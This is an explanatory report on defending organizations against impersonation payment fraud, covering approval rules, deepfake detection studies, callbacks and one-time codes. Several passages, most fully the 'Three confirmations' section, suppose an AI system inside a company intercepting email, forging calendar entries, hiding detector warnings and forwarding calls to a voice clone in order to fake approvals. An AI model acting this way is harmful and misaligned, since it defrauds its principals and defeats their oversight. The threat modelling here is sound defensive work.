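The court reasoned that two employees at one company are unlikely to fall for the same scam, because perhaps one in a few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks on it. This is reasonable for emails sent to strangers in bulk, but less convincing when an impostor has chosen both employees and can invite them to the same video call.

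Suppose an impostor fools each approver with probability q = 0.3. If their errors are independent, the chance of fooling both is q², or 0.09. If the errors have correlation r, the chance is

q² + r × q(1 − q).

At r = 0.5 this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.20. The second approver then stops about a third of the frauds that fool the first, compared with 70% if the two were independent. At r = 1 the second approver stops none of them.

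Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If each employee has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being deceived, the chance that both are deceived is 1 in 9 million if their errors are independent, but about 1 in 6,000 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Nobody can determine r from an organization chart, but its causes are easy to recognize. Two approvers may have been on the same call or read the same AI-written summary. The second may assume the first has already checked, or may work for the first and be reluctant to object. A good second approver therefore has a different manager and gets the facts from a different source. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. Two AI agents built on the same model and reading the same mailbox may well make the same mistake.

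Many organizations require approval from any M of N named people, such as two out of five directors. Business can continue when one of them is ill, but an impostor has more people to try. If each director independently has a 30% chance of being fooled, an impostor who approaches all five has about a 47% chance of fooling at least two. Requiring three approvals cuts this to about 16%. Another fix is to let any refusal freeze the order until someone investigates. The impostor must then fool the first two directors approached, which has a 9% chance of success.

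The rule also has to be built into the payment system. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Ampel, 2026), a fictional teaching case, describes a trading company that normally requires two approvers for large transfers. An employee who believes she has just seen her chief financial officer on a video call puts his electronic signature on the form herself, and the bank sends $250,000. The company's investigator recommends approvals that software enforces and no informal message can bypass. In practice, the bank's portal should refuse a payment until a second person has logged in, whatever the first employee has been told.

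### Waiting periods and holds

A waiting period gives people time to notice that something is wrong. In Ampel's story, the bank confirms the transfer at 11:15 a.m., and the employee discovers the fraud after a chance conversation at 2:30 p.m. A hold until the next day would have saved the money, but it would not have been enough at Arup, where the deception lasted about a week.

Someone also has to check the order while it waits. The payment system can notify the leader named in the order and a second person, either of whom can cancel it. An AI system that manages both their mailboxes could delete the notices, so at least one notice should arrive another way, such as on a daily printed list.

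The best person to hold a payment may be someone who was not on the call and has not heard the callers' story, like the back-office staff who stopped the New York bank's wire. Brinsa recommends that someone outside the conversation confirm the receiving account using information the callers did not supply. He also says the company should support an employee who holds a payment, even if the caller turns out to be the boss. Without that support, a junior clerk has good reason to let the payment through.

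### Who bears the loss

The law affects how much an organization can lose to unauthorized payments and how much reason its bank has to check payment orders. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers wire transfers by businesses. The bank generally bears the loss if it pays on an order that its customer did not authorize, unless the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to.

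A "commercially reasonable" security procedure need not be the best available. In the Choice Escrow case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit considered the customer's circumstances and wishes, what similar banks did, and what this bank had offered. The bank had offered dual control and Choice had refused it in writing, so Choice bore the whole loss. The court also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

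Choice argued that someone at the bank should have looked at the payment order because its memo line read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that held money for property sales. The court answered that a bank with about 400,000 checking account customers could not be expected to remember what each one did. A company that wants someone to notice odd payments therefore needs to assign its own staff to do so or pay the bank to do it.

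A company can also give its bank a recorded instruction, for example to refuse any wire to a new payee that lacks two approvals. Under the New York statute in force since June 2026, as published by the New York State Senate, the bank may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer or arrives too late to act on.

Article 4A helps much less against impersonation. If an employee with the power to send wires sends one because a cloned voice told her to, the order probably counts as authorized, and the bank does not need to rely on its security procedure. An AI system inside the customer's network creates a similar problem. A customer can sometimes shift a loss back to the bank, but not if the thief got the necessary information from "a source controlled by the customer", even if the customer was not at fault. The district court quoted this provision in *Choice Escrow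 and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*. The provision's drafters had human thieves in mind, but if an AI system used the customer's passwords, the customer would still seem to bear the loss.

British law protects small customers better. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorize, though larger businesses can agree to less protection. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring payment firms to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks them into authorizing a transfer within the United Kingdom. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look out for accounts that fraudsters use. A mid-sized manufacturer would not qualify, so on either side of the Atlantic it should assume that it will bear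 the loss if someone deceives its staff.

### Emergencies

The main objection to these controls is that they slow people down when speed matters. A hospital may need to buy equipment overnight, and a company under attack may need to shut down a system within minutes. But much ordinary business is less urgent than it seems. The Eighth Circuit pointed out that under dual control one employee can enter a payment in the morning and another can approve it in the afternoon. Choice usually knew the date of a property sale in advance, and it could have given more employees the power to approve payments.

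Organizations usually handle real emergencies with a procedure agreed beforehand. At Stockport, the chair and chief executive can use emergency powers together with two non-executive directors, who are not part of the trust's management. At Queen Victoria Hospital, the board must later ratify urgent decisions by the chair and chief executive. These procedures are faster than a full board meeting but still involve several people.

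Requiring two people to approve an action can be too slow in an emergency. An older version of NIST's control, preserved in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require dual authorization when an immediate response was necessary for public or environmental safety. The later version leaves the choice to organizations but asks them to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. An organization could reasonably let one person take reversible protective steps, such as freezing an account or disconnecting a server, but still require a second person for payments to new payees and permanent deletions. A false emergency order could then cause an outage, but one person acting on it could not empty the organization's accounts.

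Fraudsters nearly always claim urgency, so they will try to use the emergency procedure. The schedule should state who can declare an emergency and how much they can spend, and the organization should report every use to the audit committee the next day. Some delay will remain, and occasionally it will cost more than the fraud it was meant to prevent. An organization can estimate that cost in a drill and include it in c.

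## Whether people or software can recognize a fake leader

Even an organization with strict limits lets one person decide whether to follow many orders, and that person often relies on whether the sender looks and sounds like the leader. The head of the UK energy firm who sent €220,000 to fraudsters thought he recognized his boss's accent. Later experiments suggest that this kind of mistake is common.

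### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial tool that needed only two recordings of each. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged that the speaker was the same about 80% of the time. The typical listener mistook two real people with similar voices for the same person in only about 11% of such pairs.

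In a second test, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips. Since the clips averaged about five seconds, a clone might be easier to detect in a long telephone conversation.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Their 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, a difference that could be chance. In a repeat with 50 listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. These listeners heard single sentences from strangers, and the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings. A finance director who has worked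 with the chief executive for ten years might do better, but neither study tested people on voices they knew.

Lavan and colleagues also found that convincing fakes made listeners more likely to mistake real voices for AI. Listeners judged 81% of the real recordings to be human when the other voices were generic AI voices, which are easier to spot, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. Warning staff about voice clones may therefore lead them to reject more genuine calls without catching many more fakes.

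### Generated video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 matching fakes. About 118 student volunteers watched a sample, flagging 52.6% of the generated videos as fake and accepting 76.0% of the real ones. The same volunteers flagged 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which contain mostly altered faces rather than wholly generated scenes.

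Volunteers caught 76.5% of the fake videos from one commercial model, Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that a freely available model, LTX 2.3, made from a still image. They also called 24.0% of the real videos fake, so they suspected those LTX 2.3 videos about as often as real ones.

The clips were silent, lasted five seconds and showed one speaker, so the experiment is only a rough guide to live calls. On a call, the finance director can ask questions and listen for speech that doesn't match the lips, but the picture may be blurry and his boss may say she has to leave in two minutes. The recorded conference that fooled the Arup employee was in some ways closer to this experiment than to a real conversation, because he mostly watched.

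### What "it looks real" is worth

Volunteers in the DF26 experiment accepted 47.4% of the fake videos and 76.0% of the real ones as real. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.62, which measures how much the fact that a video looks real should change someone's belief that it is fake.

Suppose the finance director thinks there is a 1% chance that the chief executive on his screen is fake, which is odds of 1 to 99. If she looks real to him, he should multiply those odds by 0.62, which lowers the chance only to about 0.6%. The table applies the same calculation to the voice experiments.

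| Experiment | Fakes accepted as real | Genuine accepted as real | Likelihood ratio | A 1% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 39.2% | 67.4% | 0.58 | 0.58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, voices, first test | 58% | 62% | 0.94 | 0.94% |
| Lavan and colleagues, voices, repeat | 70% | 72% | 0.97 | 0.97% |
| Shykula and colleagues, silent video | 47.4% | 76.0% | 0.62 | 0.63% |

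Multiplying the most favourable voice ratio by the video ratio would lower a 1% suspicion that a call is fake to about 0.4%, but only if the face and the voice were independent evidence. Lowering it to 0.01% would require a check that fakes pass about a hundredth as often as genuine calls do.

A sense that something is wrong is slightly more informative. Volunteers flagged 52.6% of the fakes and 24.0% of the real videos, so they flagged fakes about 2.2 times as often. A viewer who thought there was a 1% chance of a fake should therefore raise it to about 2.2% if the chief executive looks fake. That chance is still small, but it is a good reason to spend two minutes confirming a $2 million order.

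### Automatic detectors

A detector gives each recording a score for how likely it is to be fake. Researchers often summarize its performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one that scores at random has 50%.

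Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors on their videos and got AUROCs between 44.0% and 69.7%. One detector that had reached 94.3% on an earlier collection fell to 49.8%. All nine had been trained on the same 2019 collection of altered faces, and the researchers blame much of the failure on its age. Retraining one detector on clips from a single newer generator raised its AUROC from 76.6% to 95.6% on videos from Google's Veo 3.1, which were not in its training data. Its AUROC on videos from Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70%, and retraining on a different generator lowered the average. Anyone buying a detector should therefore ask when the supplier last retrained it and on which generators.

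Regular retraining seems to help. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested successive versions of a detector made by their own company, BitMind. On a fixed set of videos that included some from recent generators, the detector's AUROC rose from 86.4% in the November 2025 version to 93.6% in the April 2026 version. The gain comes from training the later version on other videos from those generators, so it doesn't show that the detector could recognize fakes from a generator absent from its training data.

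A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in practice. On 814 videos that had circulated online in 2024, BitMind's detector had an AUROC of 82.2%. But when Miyachi and Uys allowed it to flag only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. An organization that screens thousands of calls needs a low false alarm rate, so it should ask what share of fakes a detector catches at that rate.

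Poor sound and picture quality also make fakes harder to detect. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (Univaso and San Segundo, 2025) tested a commercial detector from the company Hive on a clone of one Spanish speaker's voice. The detector rated the clean recording as certain to be fake, but its estimated probability of a fake fell to zero when the researchers added loud background chatter or severe distortion. One clip can't establish how often this happens, but a fraudster could easily play café noise during a call.

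Developers can train detectors to handle poor-quality images. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect altered faces in images with added noise, blur and compression. The winning team reached an AUROC of 91.7% on a hidden test, while the lowest-ranked team in the published results reached about 60% on the public test. The competition used still images of faces, so its results are weak evidence about calls.

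Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers have prepared for the wrong threat. Of 389 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 that addressed a specific threat, 71% focused on video of public figures. Another 28.5% dealt with audio, almost all of it recorded in advance, and none focused mainly on real-time or live-streamed fakes. Raza wants more work on detecting voice clones during phone calls. Such software would have to warn people during the call, handle compressed audio, and compare the caller's voice with earlier recordings of the person they claim to be.

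Raza acknowledges that the survey covers computer security conferences poorly, so the count of zero may partly reflect where Raza looked. Another objection is that these frauds succeed through deception and pressure, which better detectors would not remove. Raza replies that cloning tools have greatly increased the number of scams. That is a reasonable case for funding research, but a rule about confirming payments also works against human impersonators.

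### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company's software screens 10,000 calls, one of which is fake. It catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls, which is better than BitMind's result on real-world video. On average, it will raise 0.95 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about one in 530 alarms will be true.

A stricter setting may not fix this. If the software flags only 1% of genuine calls but catches 24% of fakes, as in the test by Miyachi and Uys, still only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct. It raises far fewer alarms, but it misses about three-quarters of the fakes.

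The software is much more useful on calls that are already suspicious. In the earlier example, perhaps one in 50 of the urgent, confidential orders to pay a new account is false. If the software catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls, about 28% of its alarms are true, and a call that raises no alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being fake, down from 2%. If it catches 24% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, about a third of its alarms are true, so an alarm is a useful warning. But a call that raises no alarm still has about a 1.5% chance of being fake, so the lack of an alarm is little reassurance.

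Checking every alarm can be worth the money even when few alarms are true. If each check costs $40, the checks cost about $21,000 for every fake the first detector catches. Checking all 10,000 calls would cost $400,000. The detector therefore saves money if a typical fraud would cost more than $21,000 and staff still check properly after hundreds of false alarms. They may not, because an employee who has never seen a true alarm has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

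### Asking the caller to do something

Software that swaps faces during a call can render unusual movements poorly, so a verifier can ask the caller to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head or cover one eye. A recording made in advance cannot respond, so such a request might have exposed the Arup conference as fake.

In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could detect face-swapped callers in 108 live video sessions with six volunteers. In 72 of the sessions, the volunteers used one of two free face-swapping tools to impersonate someone else. The software scored each caller first while they sat still, then while they performed a random series of gestures. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it separated real callers from fake ones, was 87.8% for sitting still and 98.8% across the gestures.

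Some gestures helped detection much more than others. Turning or leaning the head produced some of the highest scores against both tools, although with six volunteers the improvement could be chance. Smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made swaps by one of the tools, FaceFusion, harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from 91.0% to 84.0%. This may be because the researchers had switched on a feature that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face.

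The time callers took to complete a gesture was another clue, with a median of 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 and 4.0 seconds with the two tools. Part of that difference was processing time, which faster computers could reduce.

The full system wrongly accepted two of the 72 fake sessions and wrongly rejected four of the 36 genuine ones. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.03 for a caller who passes, so a pass would reduce a 1% suspicion that the caller is fake to about 0.03%. That is far lower than the 0.6% that would remain after looking at a video, although the estimate is based on only six volunteers and two tools. The system would also turn away about one in nine real executives.

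On a voice call, asking the speaker to talk in an unusual way can make a fake easier to detect. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 people performing 20 such tasks and made fake versions with voice-cloning software. With ordinary speech, machine detection had an AUROC of 56.0%, barely better than chance. With the ten best tasks, it rose to 88.7%. Whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and talking over a recording were among the most effective tasks.

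Mittal and colleagues then tested people on a harder selection of these recordings. People alone were right 72.6% of the time, and 79.4% when they could see the machine's answer. Using the machine's answer whenever the person was unsure raised accuracy to 84.5%. The machine alone did better than any of these, at 87.7%. The researchers still preferred to keep people in charge of calls, and they found that people and machines often made different mistakes. When the machine was wrong, its answer led people into error in 29.8% of cases.

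These tasks go out of date. A newer voice converter defeated six of the nine tasks that an earlier research team had proposed. An organization therefore needs to retest its tasks against current tools, just as it needs to update its detectors. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, propose a method that doesn't ask the caller to do anything. Their software estimates where on the screen the caller is looking. They argue that deepfakes cannot imitate the pattern that people's gaze follows in conversation.

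Few employees will want to ask their chief executive to whisper or turn her head, especially when she sounds annoyed. The company can remove this awkwardness by having the meeting software prompt everyone on any call about a large payment to do it. A separate test is to ask questions that only the real person could answer, which checks what the caller knows.

### Written messages

Text has no face or voice, so a recipient can judge only its style and content. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand asked employees of a technology company to tell their chief executive's writing from that of an AI model trained on his earlier messages. According to a blog post about the experiment, *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking*, the researchers took ten questions that new employees had asked the chief executive and collected answers from both him and the model. They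 invited all 800 employees to judge the answers, and 105 took part, most of whom had worked there for at least three years.

Choudhury and colleagues (2024) report that the employees were right 59% of the time. According to the blog post, the employees recognized 61% of the chief executive's answers and 57% of the model's. They therefore mistook 43% of the model's answers for his, about 0.7 times the rate at which they recognized his own. At that ratio, a message that "sounds like him" would reduce a 1% suspicion that a model wrote it only to about 0.7%. The experiment used a model from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well imitate better. A payment order is also usually shorter than an answer to a question, which leaves less style to judge.

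People also tend to be confident in their mistakes. WICPA's *Workplace survey* (2026) describes a poll in which 1,006 US workers saw two workplace messages and had to pick the one written by AI. About 48% chose wrongly, and 74% of those were confident in their answer. Everyone saw the same kind of routine message, so the percentages might differ for other texts.

Even perfect software for detecting AI-written text couldn't reliably identify an impostor, because leaders use AI to write too. Suppose every impostor uses AI, and the chief executive uses it for half of her real messages. A perfect detector would flag all of the forgeries and half of the genuine messages, so a forgery would be twice as likely to be flagged (a likelihood ratio of 2). A flag would then raise a 1% probability of forgery to only about 2%. If she used AI for nine messages in ten, the finance director would learn almost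 nothing from a flag. In practice, an unflagged message could also be forged, since an impostor can write a short message without AI.

### When a real instruction comes from AI

This use of AI is already common. TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI* reports that 35% of employees have used AI to help draft or edit sensitive texts, and that some paste the result unchanged. Recipients may dislike it. SciTechDaily's *How AI's Perfect Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* describes a study in which 95% of employees found a supervisor's message professional when AI had contributed little, compared with 69–73% when it had contributed a lot. An employee who thinks a message is lazy still has to find out whether the supervisor meant it.

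Some companies even build AI copies of their leaders. Eadicicco reports in *Want to get ahead?* that an executive at the Society for Human Resource Management, a US professional body, made a chatbot of its chief executive from his emails and public appearances. The executive uses the chatbot to get feedback on ideas before taking them to the chief executive himself. A detector that flagged the chatbot's messages as AI-generated would be correct, but the messages are not impersonation, because the executive knows they come from a chatbot.

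A recording of a real human voice can also be an unsafe basis for acting. The lawyer in the New York case was allegedly a man with a handwritten script. In a case of alteration, the chief executive might leave a genuine voice message about the factory deposit, and an AI system might change only the account number in the attached invoice. In a case of substitution, she might read aloud an order that an AI system had decided on and she had not considered. A perfect fake-voice detector would correctly flag none of these recordings.

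### Using a detector as one signal

Detectors are still useful, partly because they can catch fakes that people miss. Volunteers almost never distinguished the LTX videos from real footage, but those videos were among the easier ones for several detectors, which had AUROCs of about 80% or more on them. A detector can also screen every call without fatigue and force a fraudster to spend more time on the fake.

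*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends using several detection methods together and sending anything they flag to a person for further verification. That person should confirm the order in a way that does not depend on how the caller looks or sounds, rather than just rewatch the video, because people are poor at spotting fakes. The company should also require this confirmation for large or unusual orders even when the detectors find nothing, so that a fraudster who fools them still has to be checked.

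An AI system inside the organization could interfere with the detector. If it manages the meeting software, it might hide a warning or change the setting that controls when warnings appear. It might also be able to clone the chief executive's voice from hours of her real meetings, while an outside attacker would have only a few public speeches. The company can run the detector on a separate system and send its warnings to someone who is not on the call. Even then, the AI system could send a plain two-line email from her real account, which would contain no fake audio or video for the detector to find.

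## Confirming an instruction through a second channel

When a message shows no sign of being fake, the finance director can still check it with a callback, in which he phones the chief executive and asks what instructions she gave. What the call proves depends on where he got the number, who controls the line and what he asks.

### The callback, step by step

Suppose the order for the $2 million factory deposit has just arrived. The finance director should take these steps:

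1. Stop, and end any call in progress. A caller who stays on the line can keep giving him reasons to hurry, or hand him over to a second impostor who vouches for the first.
2. Take the chief executive's number from a record made earlier, such as a printed card. The number at the foot of the email would reach whoever wrote the email.
3. Start the new contact himself. Criminals can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but this does not divert a call that he dials. If he waits for her to ring, the call may come from an impostor, as in the campaign Mimecast described.
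4. Ask her to state the order: what it is for, how much and who receives it. A yes-or-no question would miss an altered order, and if he reads out the details first, an impostor can simply agree with them.
5. Write down the number he called, the time and what she said. Without a record, the second approver may assume that somebody made the call when nobody did.
6. If she doesn't answer, hold the payment and ring a person the company has named in advance. An impostor who knows she is on a plane may be hoping that he treats her silence as consent.

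The chief executive is unlikely to know the seller's account number by heart. She can read it from her own copy of the contract, or the finance director can confirm it with the seller in a separate callback.

A callback to a number given in the message itself can be worse than none, because it creates false confidence. In its annual survey of payments fraud, the US Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) describes a company that received new bank details by email from someone posing as a client. Its accounts staff rang the number in the email to confirm them. The company kept its money only by luck. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the real client, and a later wire bounced because the fraudster's account could not accept wires.

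### When the impostor changes the record first

A record already on file can also be false. In Baltimore, a fraudster posed as an employee of a city supplier and gave a personal email address as the contact. CBS News reports that an accounts employee approved this contact without checking with the supplier, which department policy did not require at the time. The approval gave the fraudster access to the supplier's account in the city's payment software. Other employees later approved a change of bank account, and the city sent about $803,000 in February 2025 and $721,000 in March.

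Baltimore Brew's *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (2025) adds that one employee accepted a fraudulent voided cheque as proof of a new account. Another employee approved a further change and did not recall looking at the cheque. By the time of that change, even an employee who contacted the supplier through the details on file might have reached the fraudster.

Mobile, Alabama, lost $14.7 million in October 2026 to someone posing as a city contractor. Everett (2026) reports in *Mobile's finance chief says scammers worked City Hall for months* that the impostor made contact in May and exchanged phone calls, emails and documents with the city for about two months. City staff even sent the impostor a genuine invoice from the real contractor. The city's finance director said that the invoice and the long correspondence made the request to change the bank details look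 legitimate to people higher up. On 2 October the city paid what looked like a routine monthly instalment, and two weeks later the finance director learned that the money was gone.

The contact record therefore has to predate the first contact with the person being checked, not just the order. Any change to the record needs its own callback to the old number. After the loss, Mobile's mayor proposed paying sums of a million dollars or more by paper cheque, but a cheque can also go to the wrong payee. In AFP's survey, fraud affected cheques more often than any other payment method, at 58% of organizations.

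Both cities were dealing with fake suppliers, but an attacker could change a leader's telephone number in the same way. An AI system inside the company would not need to send two months of friendly emails first. Besides restricting who may approve a change, a company can print its leaders' numbers on dated cards and hand out the cards in person.

### When two channels are independent

Two channels are independent against a particular attacker if controlling one doesn't make it easier for that attacker to control the other. For example, work email and a desk phone may be independent against a criminal who has guessed one mailbox password, but not against an AI system that administers both. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* recommends a second channel because an attacker would have to compromise both at once, but that reasoning fails if the same password gives access to both.

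To test a pair of channels, the finance director can ask who can change the number or address, who can reset the account and what software runs on the device at the other end. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for logging in to online services, allow both channels to end on the same device. The device must not leak information between them without the user's participation. An AI assistant that reads both the chief executive's email and her text messages could break that condition.

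The table compares five ways to reach her, assuming that the employee starts the contact. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these channels side by side.

| Channel | Against an outside attacker | Against an inside AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | Strong, if the number comes from an earlier record | Weak, if the system can forward calls to a voice clone |
| Mobile phone | Strong, unless a criminal has moved her number to another SIM card | Fairly strong, if the number is on a printed card and the company does not manage the phone |
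| Messaging app | Mixed, because criminals hijack accounts | Weak on the company's own app; better on a personal account that no AI assistant can use |
| Video call | Fairly strong, if he calls an account he already knows | Weak, if the system runs the calendar or the meeting software |
| Meeting in person | Very strong | Very strong as proof of who gave the order |

The desk phone drops furthest between the two columns. Many office telephones now send calls over the internet, and whoever administers the system can usually redirect an extension. NIST used to bar internet telephone numbers for confirming logins, but its *Change Log* records that it has removed the ban. Removing it may be reasonable for a website checking its users' telephones, but that doesn't make desk phones any safer for a company whose telephone system might be controlled by the AI it is worried about.

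Confirming an order in person removes doubt about who controls the line. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) retells a true story about someone who received an urgent payment order in their boss's name while the boss was sitting next to them. If the chief executive is in another city, a colleague there can walk to her office and ask, provided the finance director already has a reliable way to reach that colleague. Even a meeting provides little evidence about substitution, since she may sincerely confirm an order that an AI system in effect chose for her.

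### Three confirmations that amount to one

Suppose the manufacturer buys its email, calendar and telephone service from one supplier and runs all three through a single administrator account. An AI system that handles technical support uses this account to reset passwords and set up new staff.

An AI system sends the finance director an order for $2 million in the chief executive's name. He replies to ask whether the order is real, and the system intercepts the reply and answers yes. He checks her calendar and finds an entry the system has added for that morning, "Approve factory deposit". He then calls her extension, and the system forwards the call to a voice clone, which gives the correct amount and payee because the system wrote the order. He now has three confirmations, all produced by the system, and the chief executive is unaware of them.

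Some rough numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each of the three services separately. If the services are independent, the chance of controlling all three is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or 8 in a million. Now add a 1% chance that the attacker gets the shared administrator account. The chance of controlling all three rises to slightly over 1%, about 1,250 times higher. Checking a fourth service under the same account would hardly change this figure. Ringing a personal mobile that is outside the account, and that the attacker has a separate 2% chance of controlling, would cut it to about 1 in 5,000.

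These percentages are invented, but any shared account sets a similar lower limit. If an AI system holds the account as part of its job, the 1% is the chance that the system misuses it, which is much harder to estimate than the chance that someone steals the password.

A company can reduce the risk that a confirmation call is diverted by giving the telephone system its own administrator and requiring two people to approve call forwarding for senior staff. It should also keep at least one way of reaching each leader that does not run through its own systems.

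### Code words, personal questions and one-time codes

If the finance director cannot be sure of the channel, he can ask for something that only the chief executive should know.

The simplest secret is a code word that the chief executive and the employee have agreed in person. It costs nothing and works on a bad line, but anyone who hears it can use it again. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing the word, using it weekly for a year gives about a 41% chance of exposure. An impostor can try to get the employee to say it first ("just so I know it's you"), so the rule has to be that the person giving the order says it. People also forget words they rarely use. The employee can't tell a chief executive who has forgotten the word from an impostor who never knew it, and if he accepts an order without it once, he will find it hard to refuse the next caller.

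A question based on shared knowledge needs no preparation. The Ferrari executive's question about a recommended book is an example. But an impostor may find the answer in an interview, on social media or in a mailbox, and the real person may not remember it. The best subject is something the two people recently discussed face to face and never wrote down. Meeting transcription software makes such subjects rarer, and an AI system inside the organization may be able to read the transcripts. Even for ordinary accounts, NIST tells services not to prompt users for standard personal details, such as a first pet's name, when they choose a password.

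One-time codes avoid the problem of reuse. The finance director and the chief executive each keep a copy of a printed grid of random numbers. To confirm an instruction, the finance director asks for the number in, say, row C, column 4. The chief executive reads it out, and both cross it off. This is a challenge and response, because the finance director picks the cell and the chief executive needs the grid to answer. NIST calls the numbers on such a grid "look-up secrets". It requires them to be random, at least six digits long, valid for only one successful use, and delivered securely, for example in person or by post. An impostor has a one in a million chance of guessing a six-digit number, and NIST requires a limit on failed attempts.

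Such a grid can still leak. Someone may photograph it, or the chief executive may keep a picture of it on a phone that her AI assistant can search. An impostor can also relay the challenge. He rings the finance director, pretending to be the chief executive, while an accomplice rings the chief executive, pretending to be the finance director. When the finance director asks for C4, the accomplice asks the chief executive for C4 and passes on her answer. For this reason, NIST warns that look-up secrets do not resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a secret. The relay is much harder if the finance director dials the chief executive's known number himself.

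The number in C4 is also unrelated to the factory. It is good evidence that she has the grid, but she still has to state the order, unless the company uses cryptographic signatures that depend on the order's contents.

Agreed secrets appear to be much less common than callbacks. In AFP's survey, 42% of organizations used passcodes known only to the two parties to a wire transfer, and about half of those users rated them very effective.

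### What the FBI and NIST recommend

In its May 2025 warning about impersonated US officials, the FBI advised people not to assume that a message is authentic because it appears to come from a senior official. They should find a phone number for the official independently and call it. If someone they know writes from a new number or platform, they should verify the new details through a platform they have already confirmed or through a trusted source. The FBI also advised people never to give anyone a login code by email or message, and suggested that families agree on a secret word or phrase.

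The same warning tells people to look for distorted hands and listen for odd word choices, but it acknowledges that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Listeners and viewers did poorly in the experiments described earlier, so the advice to call is more useful. But that advice assumes an outside attacker, and a platform that an employee confirmed last year offers little protection if an AI system has run it since.

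NIST's requirements are more exact, although it wrote them for a computer that checks a user's login. The computer sends a random, single-use code of at least six digits through one channel, and the user must return it through the other within ten minutes. NIST bars email because an attacker might open the mailbox with only a password, or intercept or reroute the message. It allows calls and texts over the public telephone network, but a service that uses them must offer users an alternative and should look for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card. NIST also treats a new telephone number as a new means of logging in, with its own procedure for adding it, a safeguard that Baltimore's contact records lacked.

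In the 2025 edition, NIST stopped accepting a method in which the user compares two codes and presses a button to approve. People pressed the button without comparing the codes, and attackers sent repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop. A chief executive who gets nine callbacks a day asking "Did you send this?" may behave in the same way. Asking her to state the amount serves the same purpose as making a user copy a code from one channel to the other. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* suggests that an employee could ask the person requesting a payment to approve a notification on their phone. By NIST's reasoning, that person should also have to copy a code between the two channels.

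A company cannot adopt the login rules unchanged. A successful login connects a device to a session, but the finance director needs to confirm that a particular person gave a particular order. The ten-minute limit works for a telephone call, but not when the leader is on a flight. Employees may also be embarrassed to ask a leader for a code, whereas a computer requests one automatically.

### How the US military authenticates a nuclear order

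The best-known system of prearranged codes verifies orders from the US president to use nuclear weapons. Many details are secret, but former officers have described the outline. The president carries a card of codes, nicknamed the "biscuit". In a conference call with military commanders, an officer at the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, and the president answers with the matching code from the card. The command centre then sends a short coded message to the launch crews. In an underground missile post, two officers compare the message with codes from a locked safe, and both must agree it is valid before they act.

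Each person in this chain receives codes before any emergency, by a route that an impostor on the telephone has no access to, so nobody has to recognize the president's voice. The crews use different codes from the president's. An impostor using a voice clone would fail at the first challenge without the president's code card.

The card is also the weak point, because a leader can lose it. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 2010 memoir *Without Hesitation* that President Clinton's codes went missing for months in about 2000. When an official came to inspect them, an aide would say that the president had them but was too busy to be disturbed, and the official would accept this without seeing the card. A company that gives its leaders code cards should ask to see them every few months and replace any that a leader cannot produce.

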